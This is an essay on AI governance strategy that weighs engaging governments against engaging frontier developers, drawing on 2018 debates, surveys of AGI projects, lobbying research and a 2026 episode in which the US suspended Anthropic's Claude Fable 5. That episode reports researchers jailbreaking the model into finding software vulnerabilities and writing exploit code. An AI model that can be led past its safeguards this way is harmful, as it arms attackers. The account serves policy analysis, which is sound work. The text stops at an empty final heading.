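# Engaging governments and international organisations on AI risk: when it is worth the effort and when other actors matter more

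## What engaging governance bodies means and how the question arose

Artificial intelligence may become capable enough to cause mass death or permanently strip humanity of power. This could happen through misuse, conflict between states, or loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Anyone who wants to reduce this risk has to decide whom to influence. Governments and international organisations are one choice. Others are frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models), their staff, investors, universities, journalists and voters.

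A researcher who spends three months on a submission to a ministry cannot spend those months on a company's safety policy, and there have been few such researchers. Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed that around 60 people were then working on AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. Some worked on AI developers' policies and others on governments' policies.

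### The bodies

A governance body is a state institution, or an organisation of states, that can set or shape rules for AI. Inside a state, the executive (the head of government and the ministries) runs policy day to day, spends the budget and negotiates abroad. The legislature passes laws and can question the executive in public. A regulator applies the law to particular companies, as the European Union's AI Office does with developers of general-purpose models. Security agencies, including the armed forces and intelligence services, guard against hostile uses of AI and want to use it themselves.

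AI security institutes are a newer kind of body. They test advanced models and advise on their risks, usually without the power to block a release. Several governments founded theirs as AI safety institutes. The British one is a research organisation within the ministry for science and technology.

The United Nations has the widest membership of any international organisation and, for much of its business, needs consensus among nearly 200 countries. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy economies, issues principles and recommendations. The G7 and the G20 bring together the leaders of large economies under a chair that changes every year. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical requirements that companies adopt voluntarily, unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. ISO's members are national standards organisations, some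 of them private, so it fits the definition only loosely.

States can also work in small groups without a secretariat. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted other heads of government about a plan for regulating AI. Mark Carney of Canada replied within ten minutes that his country would join.

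### What engagement consists of

Engagement means sustained contact that aims to influence a governance body. Briefings are the most familiar form. When the EU's heads of government met in Dublin on 13 November 2026 for their first summit on AI, the programme included briefings by two outsiders, according to The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*. They were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI. Hinton joined the discussion of AI's effects on society and Mensch the one on competitiveness, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). People who brief officials on risk usually share the agenda with other speakers and topics, and at this summit the leaders discussed money and infrastructure for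 European models as well as international safeguards.

Technical advice is narrower. An expert tells officials what a system can do or where a safeguard fails. At the end of November 2026, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), warned their prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times quoted the passage in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. De Zoete and Burnikell were writing from inside the state, but outside researchers can reach the prime minister indirectly by giving such an institute findings that it trusts enough to pass on.

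Governments also publish drafts and invite comments, known as consultation responses. Several organisations from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where time and money do the most good, sent feedback on the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. Clarke says such work aims to make new rules sensitive to the risks of advanced systems as well as present ones. Drafting takes more work, because outsiders write a text or a detailed scheme for officials to adopt. Clarke's overview includes the example of a white paper on how governments could monitor AI development. The work goes into the details, because a single loophole can make a regulation useless.

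In a secondment, an organisation lends one of its staff to the government. Fellowships are similar. For example, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy set up a technology policy fellowship that placed people in Washington offices. Advocacy means trying to get a particular measure adopted, and much of the skill is in working out who should ask whom, and when. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for example, advocated a commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

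Most of these activities are insider work, which means direct and largely private contact with officials, within the limits of what those officials consider feasible. Outsider work applies public pressure through the press, open letters, campaigns and elections. For example, within a day of a United Nations debate on AI in September 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a public message to the governments. Aguirre welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination and said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

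The two kinds of work overlap in practice. Segerie (2026), in *The invisible side of AI governance*, gives the example of ControlAI, another campaign group, briefing a member of parliament. The contact is direct, as in insider work, but it is fairly visible and is with a legislator rather than a ministry. Segerie has done both kinds of work and thinks that people in AI safety neglect the private kind, since most public writing on strategy deals with the visible kind. Social Change Lab, a research group that Transformer quotes in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, came to nearly the opposite view and found most advocacy "insider-focused" and cut off from public energy. Segerie is describing what people write about strategy, while Social Change Lab is describing the advocacy itself. Private work also leaves few records, so nobody has a reliable count of it.

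### Political will and counterfactual effect

Whether either kind of work succeeds depends heavily on political will, meaning the readiness of people with authority to make sacrifices to reduce AI risk. Speeches are weak evidence of political will, and spending is somewhat better. Britain's latest budget, for example, added £500 million for a package that covers testing frontier models, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office (2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A decision that gave up investment in the country, or access to a leading model, would be better evidence still. In the United States, President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An adviser can do little in Washington with even an excellent draft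 treaty while that remains the position.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay, argues that extra effort now does more good through advocacy and engagement than through research. The author admits to having a stake in the answer. The essay compares advocacy and engagement only with research, so even a reader who accepts its argument could still conclude that the extra effort should be directed at companies.

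The counterfactual effect of an effort is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is very hard to observe. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI might outrun the human ability to control it, and his office announced that he would seek an international agreement. Many people could claim some of the credit. De Zoete and Burnikell's letter had reached him the day before. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, pointed out that he and fellow MPs had published a report a fortnight earlier with many of the principles that Burnham now took up. Burnham had also spoken that weekend to the heads of two frontier developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The week before, a cyberattack that he believed AI had assisted had forced services at the work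 and pensions ministry offline. He might well have made the same statement without any one of these, so an organisation that counts the statement as its own success has to discount what he would have said anyway.

### The 2018 workshop

Jade Leung and Seth Baum put the question in roughly its present form at an Effective Altruism Global conference in 2018. Leung worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and studied how large technology firms deal with governments, especially the security and defence parts of the American and Chinese states. Baum came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and spent much of his time with policy people in Washington, where his background in nuclear weapons helped him join conversations about AI.

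*The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy* (Leung and Baum, 2018) is a transcript that records two motions. The first was that people who work on AI strategy "should be actively engaging with National Security and Defense components" of the US government. Baum was broadly in favour and Leung was much warier, though she did not rule out contact. The second was about whether multilateral institutions, meaning the UN and similar bodies whose members are states, were useful to engage with and, if so, for what. Leung was pessimistic about them, even though she had trained in global governance, where people tend to be hopeful about such institutions.

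During the second debate Baum raised a doubt that applied to both. If states are not the actors that matter, he said, "maybe we have better things to do with our time". A survey he had published the year before gave him reason to take this doubt seriously. It found that most projects aimed at artificial general intelligence were in companies and universities, while governments ran few, and those tended to be small. He said it could make sense to engage companies and universities as well as national governments, or possibly instead of them.

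Given this doubt, the value of engagement depends on who makes the decisions that matter, and that can change from one decade to the next. A second problem is that even an official with real power may do exactly what she would have done without the meeting. Leung asked Baum for the best example of an international conversation that had changed how states behaved, and he had none ready. At the close he conceded that they had not fully answered whether engagement was worth the time. He provisionally advised putting at least some effort into it, without staking everything on it, and proceeding cautiously and skilfully. Leung most wanted the audience to remember the caution.

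### How the work is supposed to have an effect

Two years later Allan Dafoe, also of the Future of Humanity Institute, described how research leads to results in two stages. Research first produces assets, which later help people make important decisions well. Those people may be AI researchers, activists, chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state. The assets include technical solutions, a shared understanding of the risks, competent advisers, and the standing that gets those advisers a hearing. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than the written findings, above all the expertise, connections and authority that people gain by doing the research. The figure is his own guess, but he supported the idea behind it with the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and so helped others to see early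 that the world would need some form of international control. The attempt to achieve it, in 1945 and 1946, depended on espionage, bargaining with the Soviet Union and the character of a few individuals. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer, but Bernard Baruch, who had to argue for it, distorted it and argued badly. Dafoe concluded that a blueprint written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, and that experts do better to be ready to adapt what they know and to have the trust of the decision-makers.

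This helps explain why organisations build relationships with officials long before they have a specific request. It also makes the work hard to evaluate, since the theory predicts years without a visible result whether the effort is useful preparation or wasted.

Dafoe lists both companies and states as decision-makers, and he thought the right emphasis between them depended on the kind of danger one expects. Someone who fears a single system that rapidly improves itself and soon surpasses human abilities should concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. There is more reason to work with existing institutions if one expects harm to come through many ordinary channels, such as an unstable nuclear balance or a concentration of economic power. He took both possibilities seriously and recommended a broad portfolio of work.

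### The position in December 2026

A few companies build the frontier models, as Baum's survey gave reason to expect. Some of their leaders now ask governments to intervene. In September 2026, the heads of major AI firms pleaded with the United Nations to set controls on the technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The European Union and some American states have binding rules. At the US federal level, the White House and the largest companies have signed an accord. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that under this accord no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions.

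Discussions with officials have changed more than who owns the technology. In 2018 Baum mostly avoided raising superintelligence in his meetings because the people he met dismissed it. Heads of government now bring up loss of control themselves. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a compact on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027, but he has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then to act.

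## Who holds the decisions that determine AI risk

Baum doubts whether states are the actors that matter. The answer depends on the decision, because AI risk turns on several decisions that different people make. A company's executives decide whether to start training a model, but they have no say in whether a chip designer may sell to China. A useful first step is to list these decisions and identify who can ordinarily make each one, who can block it, and who can compel it against the wishes of those in charge.

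The table covers six decisions. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Deploying a model internally means using it inside the company, for example to write code or do AI research, whether or not the company releases it to customers. The home state is the country whose law governs the developer's headquarters, which is the United States for most leading developers.

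| Decision | Who can take it | Who can block it | Who can compel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a more capable model | The developer's executives and board | Investors and suppliers of computing power, by withholding it; the home state, by law | The home state, by commissioning a project or taking one over |
| Deploy it internally | The developer's executives, often without outsiders knowing | Staff who refuse to take part; the home state, if it gives itself the right to inspect | The home state, in an emergency |
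| Release it | The developer | The home state, by export control or informal request; cloud companies that host the model; other states, within their own markets | A government can demand access for its own agencies and penalise a refusal |
| Secure the weights | The developer and the cloud companies it uses | Nobody openly, though thieves and disloyal staff can defeat the effort | The home state, by law; large customers, by contract |
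| Sell advanced chips | Chip designers and manufacturers; data-centre owners who rent out computing power | The US government, through licences; the buyer's own government | Hardly anyone, since a seller can still refuse after a government lifts a ban |
| Slow down jointly | The leading developers together, or their governments together | Any leading developer that carries on, or a government that protects it | Each state at home; across borders, only states that have agreed to enforce it |

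Training, internal deployment, release and chip sales are dangerous when someone goes ahead with them, so the power to block them matters most. The power to compel matters most for securing model weights and jointly slowing AI development, because these are protective measures and the danger is that nobody takes them.

Companies make up most of the column for who can take the decisions, while states appear throughout the other two columns. But many of the entries for states describe powers that a government has not used or would first have to create. For example, when President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, he expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or advance clearance for developing or distributing them, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Developers may volunteer a model for a government security review, and Skadden's *New AI Executive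 Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that companies consider allowing up to 30 days for it before a release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House first proposed 90 days, but it postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness and then shortened the period.

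### Leung's argument that companies should lead

In another talk in 2018, Leung built on her scepticism about states to make a positive case for companies. She accepted the usual case for states, which is that they have unique political authority, only they can legislate, and their job is to provide public goods. But she thought a fast-moving technology weakens their ability to use these advantages, especially in the early years when the rules are taking shape.

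Her first proposition was that states are ill-equipped to lead in those years. Legislators write laws as if the technology will not change, so the laws go out of date when it advances suddenly. Officials lack the in-house expertise to judge an uncertain technology, so she expected them either to restrict it early out of fear or to do too little too late. The problems are also global, while a state's mandate ends at its border.

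The second proposition was that private AI labs are better placed to lead, and perhaps best placed. Their staff build the systems, so they learn in real time where the technology is going. The labs also recruit and sell across the world, which gives them practice in working under many jurisdictions at once.

Leung's third proposition was about whether a company would use its position well. She argued that labs have reasons to lead in a way that serves the public, even assuming that they pursue profit. Clumsy regulation is expensive, and her examples from biotechnology were blanket bans on some products and export controls. A firm that wants to avoid such rules has reason to act first and do what a public-spirited regulator would have asked for. Public opinion gives companies another reason to serve the public. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had recently faced protests from the public and their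 own employees over how they used AI, and they had responded. A company that thinks far ahead also needs functioning markets and stable societies to sell into.

She also had two precedents. Companies that synthesise DNA voluntarily began screening orders for malicious customers, and the practice became US policy a couple of years later. IBM and the security firm RSA helped bring strong encryption to market, and much of their work became American standards that then spread abroad. In both cases private firms wrote workable rules before any government did. But a voluntary scheme doesn't cover firms that choose not to join, and if the technology is dangerous enough, even one such firm could pose too great a risk.

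Leung accepted much of this. She said that company leadership is not sufficient, because companies cannot pass laws, often need outsiders to check that they keep their promises, and can have interests that diverge from the public's. When the audience pressed her, she said that some companies do not care about safety and ethics and get away with it. When someone raised the fact that nobody elects an AI lab, she answered that one might trade some democracy for speed and better design, but she had not worked out what recourse people would have if the labs went the wrong way.

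A reader who commented on the transcript thought she had caricatured regulation. A government can set broad principles and leave the detail to experts. It can require a firm to show that it has taken suitable precautions, without prescribing which ones, or make senior managers legally responsible. The reader cited Britain's regulators of fertility treatment and nuclear power as good examples. This answers the point about outdated laws well, but such a regulator still needs staff who can tell a good safety case from a bad one.

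Leung later became chief technology officer of what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that attempts to supply the expertise she said governments lacked. Her move does not prove that she changed her mind about who should lead.

### Who builds the systems

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) gives some support to the claim that companies lead the technology. Baum tried to list every active project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, most of them in companies and universities, and few had military connections. For the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched more widely and found 72 projects in 37 countries. About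 half were in private corporations, and only nine had identifiable military links, mostly for basic research. They found no large government project and inferred that governments might matter mainly as regulators of private work.

The number of projects is a crude guide to who matters, because the largest had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. The three largest that Baum listed in 2017 were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic effort in Lausanne, and only the first two went on to build frontier models. Both surveys also relied on published information, and the 2020 search was mainly in English, so they could easily have missed a secret programme.

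Even a perfect count of projects would show only who could start training a model. The surveys also recorded where the projects were, and those data favour working with governments. Almost half of the 2020 projects were in the United States and five were in China. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that the concentration in the US and allied countries could make international policy much easier. If a handful of companies build the dangerous systems and most of them answer to the same government, working with that government is an obvious way to try to influence them together.

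### The reply on behalf of states

The case for states starts from what Leung conceded. Only a state can bind every competitor in its market, inspect companies against their will, punish those that break the rules, and make treaties with other states. A developer that delays a model out of caution may lose customers to a rival that does not, and it cannot order the rival to wait.

Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected governments to become much more active once serious security threats emerged, though he granted that private actors may continue to fund most AI research. He also thought governments were unlikely to stay passive if safety failures became increasingly damaging. Private actors cannot provide some remedies on their own, including binding regulation, international agreements and enormous research spending. He concluded that governments will matter in most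 of the scenarios in which AI governance work turns out to be very useful.

Garfinkel argued that governments are likely to get involved in the scenarios where work against catastrophe can make a difference, not that they will take charge of AI in general. Most of those scenarios include a visible threat, which draws governments in. If AI never threatens anyone's security, governments may well leave it to companies, but then the work had little to prevent. The difficult case for this argument is the one that Dafoe thought called for concentrating on AI's builders, in which a single system improves itself so fast that it causes harm before any government has reacted. The argument also leaves open whether governments that get involved will act sensibly.

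In a workshop she gave with Baum, Leung named large firms and the military and security side of government as probably the two most important actors. She objected to treating states in general, as they appear at the United Nations, as the ones in charge.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took a leading model off the market. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence.

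Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from using both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

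The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the cause. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. They used it to have Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large stake in the result.

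Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also raised more false alarms on ordinary programming work. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos again (more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on when its other partners, including foreign ones, could use Mythos again.

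The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended nearly two years of testing with the government. Still, the executive order had only invited companies to offer early access, and four weeks after Trump signed it, the government had a firm promise of it from a leading developer.

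Before the suspension ended, two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). The general release followed in July. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) describes technical testing and discussions with OpenAI's executives before the release.

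No formal rule required any of this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying that the company didn't need one. OpenAI complied with the request even though it had said that a staggered release was not its preferred way to launch models. The request came within two weeks of the order against Anthropic, so OpenAI's executives had a recent example of what the government could do to a company that refused.

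### How Leung's premises have held up

States are slow, as Leung claims, when they have to make new rules, but they can act quickly under existing ones. Officials pulled Fable in three days because they relied on national security powers they already had. New rules for chips took far longer. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent time on them in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department did not issue a rule against this until November 2026, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule long-awaited. The rule also repealed a Biden administration chip regulation that the department had already said it would not enforce.

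Governments now employ experts who can test a frontier model, but officials can still make decisions without relying on them. In the weeks before the launch of Fable, Britain's AI Security Institute, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the British institute, later tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Yet the finding that set off the order came from Amazon. If Anthropic is right about how little the jailbreak added, the officials behind the order either did not consult the government's own testers, overrode them, or knew something they have not made public. The first two possibilities would fit Leung's prediction of a clampdown out of fear.

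The United States can exercise power beyond its borders, while other states mostly cannot. The Fable order affected customers all over the world because the company that served them was American. The November chip rule goes further. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It can apply even to chips already installed, if the data centre's owner starts renting them to such a customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that advanced chips going to five more countries, including Brazil and Singapore, now need licences, with an exemption for qualifying American companies there. Leung had a hint of this in 2018, when a researcher at a multinational company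 remarked during the workshop with Baum that his colleagues in India could not see all of his work because of encryption controls that states had agreed on.

Other governments had no comparable power in June. They could have banned Fable at home, but they could not restore their citizens' access to it while the US government objected. A British or Brazilian official may have real power over how people use a model in her own country but almost none over whether it exists.

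The evidence on company incentives is harder to interpret. Much of what Anthropic did fits Leung's third proposition. It limited Mythos to a select group before offering Fable to the public, and in the month before the launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It set its classifiers to block many harmless requests, which annoyed users. Since the suspension, it has been drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which is the sort of private standard she had in mind.

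But leading early was supposed to spare a company from costly interventions, and Leung gave export controls as one example. Anthropic had worked closely with the government for weeks on the approach behind the June executive order and still faced export controls. Other companies may conclude that caution offers little protection. The good relations may have shortened the suspension, but nobody outside the talks can tell.

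Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company was racing OpenAI to go public, which gave it a reason to keep its best product on sale. The race also gave it a reason to improve relations with the US government, since investors would worry if the government could switch off its models at will. Other developers have sometimes paused work voluntarily, and have also weakened earlier pledges to do so. Companies' incentives change too much with circumstances to justify relying on companies alone.

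In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute, and objected that this order had followed no such process. When the controls ended, it asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Equal rules would benefit Anthropic, which the government had just singled out. They would also fill the gap left open in 2018 by Leung, who wanted to see a company like Anthropic in the lead.

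Her picture of the state also needs to allow for divisions within it. Baum had already warned against treating the security community as a single entity. In 2026 the Commerce Department issued the order against Anthropic, while two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. Earlier that year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, publicly warned that restricting access to the best American models departed from the president's own strategy. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced the November chip rule but stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, so someone who had spent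 a year getting to know the bureau's staff might have been talking to the wrong people.

### Deciding now and being able to decide

On 11 June 2026, it was still up to Anthropic whether Fable 5 stayed on sale. A day later the US government was making that decision. No law had changed, and the government could already have made the decision earlier if it had chosen to.

A dormant power like this is more useful for some decisions than for others. To use it, a government needs a legal instrument, enough information to act in time, and the political will to accept the consequences. The US government has shown that it can have all three at once when the decision is whether to release an American model. It may lack the information to control internal deployment, since a company can use a model for its own research without announcing it. For a joint slowdown that includes China, it would need China's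 agreement, and the two countries have only begun to talk.

A government power can also influence companies when it isn't being used. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 after only a request, and Anthropic made its promises soon after the suspension. Companies take account of what a government might do, so an outsider who makes government action more likely can change a company's conduct without any new law.

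Advocates who approach a developer are trying to change a choice that its executives are already making, and a good argument could affect the next release. With a government, they often have to persuade it to take up a decision that it has left to others and then to decide well, and success at the first does not guarantee the second. The US government took up the question of Fable because it feared that hostile actors would use the model for cyberattacks, and its order restricted access by nationality. The order did not limit the training of the next model, or the use of AI by American staff inside the company, where a loss of control could begin.

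## Whether contact with officials changes what governments do

To change a government's decision, an outsider has to get a hearing and change an official's mind, and the new view then has to survive among that official's colleagues. Economists and political scientists have studied these steps in ordinary policy, sometimes with randomised experiments. There is much less evidence on AI advocacy, and most of it comes from the advocates themselves.

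### Getting the meeting

Groups whose members give money to politicians also tend to meet politicians. This doesn't prove that the money bought the meeting, since politicians like to meet their allies, who also like to donate. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, separated the two explanations with an experiment in the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted more members of the House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 districts, CREDO found around a dozen of its own members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting, and it emailed the representative's office to ask for one. All the visitors were both political donors and concerned constituents. CREDO described them as donors to a random third of the offices, and only as concerned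 constituents to the rest.

Nearly half of the offices agreed to some kind of meeting, and mentioning donations made little difference to that (48% against 43%). But visitors were much more likely to meet the representative or the chief of staff when the office knew about the donations (12.5%, or eight offices out of 64) than when it did not (2.4%, or three out of 127). Because there were so few of these meetings, the size of the gap is uncertain, though it is unlikely to be due to chance.

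The experiment provides very little evidence about policy. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, and several offices that never answered the emails ended up supporting it. Congress never voted on the bill.

For people who work on AI risk, this is a reason to distrust counts of meetings. An organisation that met a hundred junior staffers, who rarely have any say over policy, can report the same number of meetings as a company that met a hundred chiefs of staff. AI companies with money to give probably have an advantage in reaching senior people in Congress. The result may not carry over to a regulator's civil servants, because they have no campaigns to fund.

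### From a briefing to a policy

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether presenting research findings to mayors changes what their local governments do. They worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, which holds a convention for incoming mayors every four years. From 1,818 mayors at the 2016 convention, they picked 881 at random and invited them to a 45-minute session. A local presenter explained that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, described the trials that had found this, and handed out a short written summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which towns were in which group telephoned the town halls to ask whether they sent such letters.

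In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points. To estimate this, the researchers compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, found a gap of roughly four points, and scaled it up to allow for the invited mayors who never came. Comparing mayors who came with mayors who stayed away would have been misleading, because keen mayors are more likely both to attend and to try new things. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 20 points.

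Tax officials who had not attended also became more accurate in their beliefs about the letters, so the mayors had probably passed the information on. In a companion experiment with 764 municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found that about a quarter did not change their estimate of a policy's effect after learning a study's result. On average, though, officials gave the evidence substantial weight, and they gave larger studies more weight.

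This result is more encouraging about briefings than Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, which expects a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing. Segerie bases this on a study of ten-minute doorstep conversations, which shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, even though he considers long personal conversations the most effective form of persuasion known. The mayors, however, already wanted more tax revenue, and the presenter offered them a cheap and uncontroversial way to get it at an event run by an organisation they trusted. Hjort and colleagues warn that a costlier or more sensitive policy might not spread like this. They also cannot rule out that a bare recommendation, with no evidence behind it, would have worked as well. Asking companies to report serious AI incidents to a ministry is a little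 like sending a reminder letter, but stopping a training run is a very different kind of policy.

Governments can fail to keep using a policy even when it is cheap and works. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that departments in 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to government services. A typical trial tested a new wording for a letter about unpaid traffic fines. City staff had helped design the trials and dealt with legal and political objections beforehand, and the team presented the results to them. The cities went on to use the tested version in only 27% of cases.

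Cities were only slightly more likely to adopt the versions that had clearly worked (30%) than the rest (25%). DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in a policy brief on the same trials that 118 researchers and practitioners had expected a much larger difference. On average, they predicted that cities would adopt 47% of the versions that clearly worked and 11% of those that did nothing or made things worse.

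The best predictor of whether a city kept using a letter or email it had tested was whether it already sent one before the trial. When cities tested new wording for an existing letter or email, they kept the new wording in 14 of 21 cases. When they tested a new letter or email, they went on using it in 6 of 52. The gap also appears between departments of the same city, and for online messages that cost almost nothing to send, so neither money nor the city's competence explains it well. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it to inertia, because staff already send an existing letter routinely, while somebody has to decide to send a new one again. City employees said it would help most if decision-makers made the change a priority, and rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least helpful.

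One of the more concrete successes claimed in AI policy fits this pattern. Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the OECD runs a reporting framework in which companies publicly answer questions about how they manage risk. Segerie says that his organisation, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), helped to get questions added on whistleblower protection and on the thresholds beyond which a risk becomes unreasonable. The companies were going to get a questionnaire anyway. Most of what people want governments to do about loss of control can't be added to an existing document in this way, so the 6 in 52 may be the better guide. On the other hand, presidents and prime ministers rarely take a personal interest in the wording of a traffic fine, and when they do take an interest in something, they can overcome a good deal of inertia.

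### When someone is on the other side

Hardly anyone lobbies against reminder letters, whereas *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) examines contested policy. To get a fair sample of what lobbyists in Washington work on, including obscure issues that never make the news, the researchers drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the busiest. They then asked a lobbyist at each one for the most recent federal issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002. The team interviewed more than 300 people, identified 2,221 leading advocates on 214 sides, and followed each issue for about four years.

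About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, according to Baumgartner and colleagues. One of the best single predictors of success was whether a side was defending existing policy. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Baumgartner and his colleagues attribute this to each side usually including both rich and poor groups.

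Susan Yackee's review (2010) raises two good objections. First, policy changed on 40% of the issues within four years, which she points out could equally well be called frequent. Second, the book treats allies in government as a resource that lobbyists bring to a policy dispute, whereas Yackee suspects that lobbying often aims to win those allies. About 40% of the advocates in the study were officials themselves. If she is right, much useful engagement consists of finding officials who already lean the right way and giving them what they need to argue with their colleagues.

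People who want binding US federal rules for frontier developers are asking for change, so they face the odds that challengers usually face. Supporters of the EU's AI Act are defending existing policy, because the Act is already law. But the book's sample consists mainly of issues that involved Congress, and it probably undercounts decisions that agencies take on their own. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, for example, came three days after the model's release, too soon for a lobbying campaign of the kind the book describes. The study is also observational, so it can't show how any one issue would have gone without lobbying.

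### The record of AI advocacy

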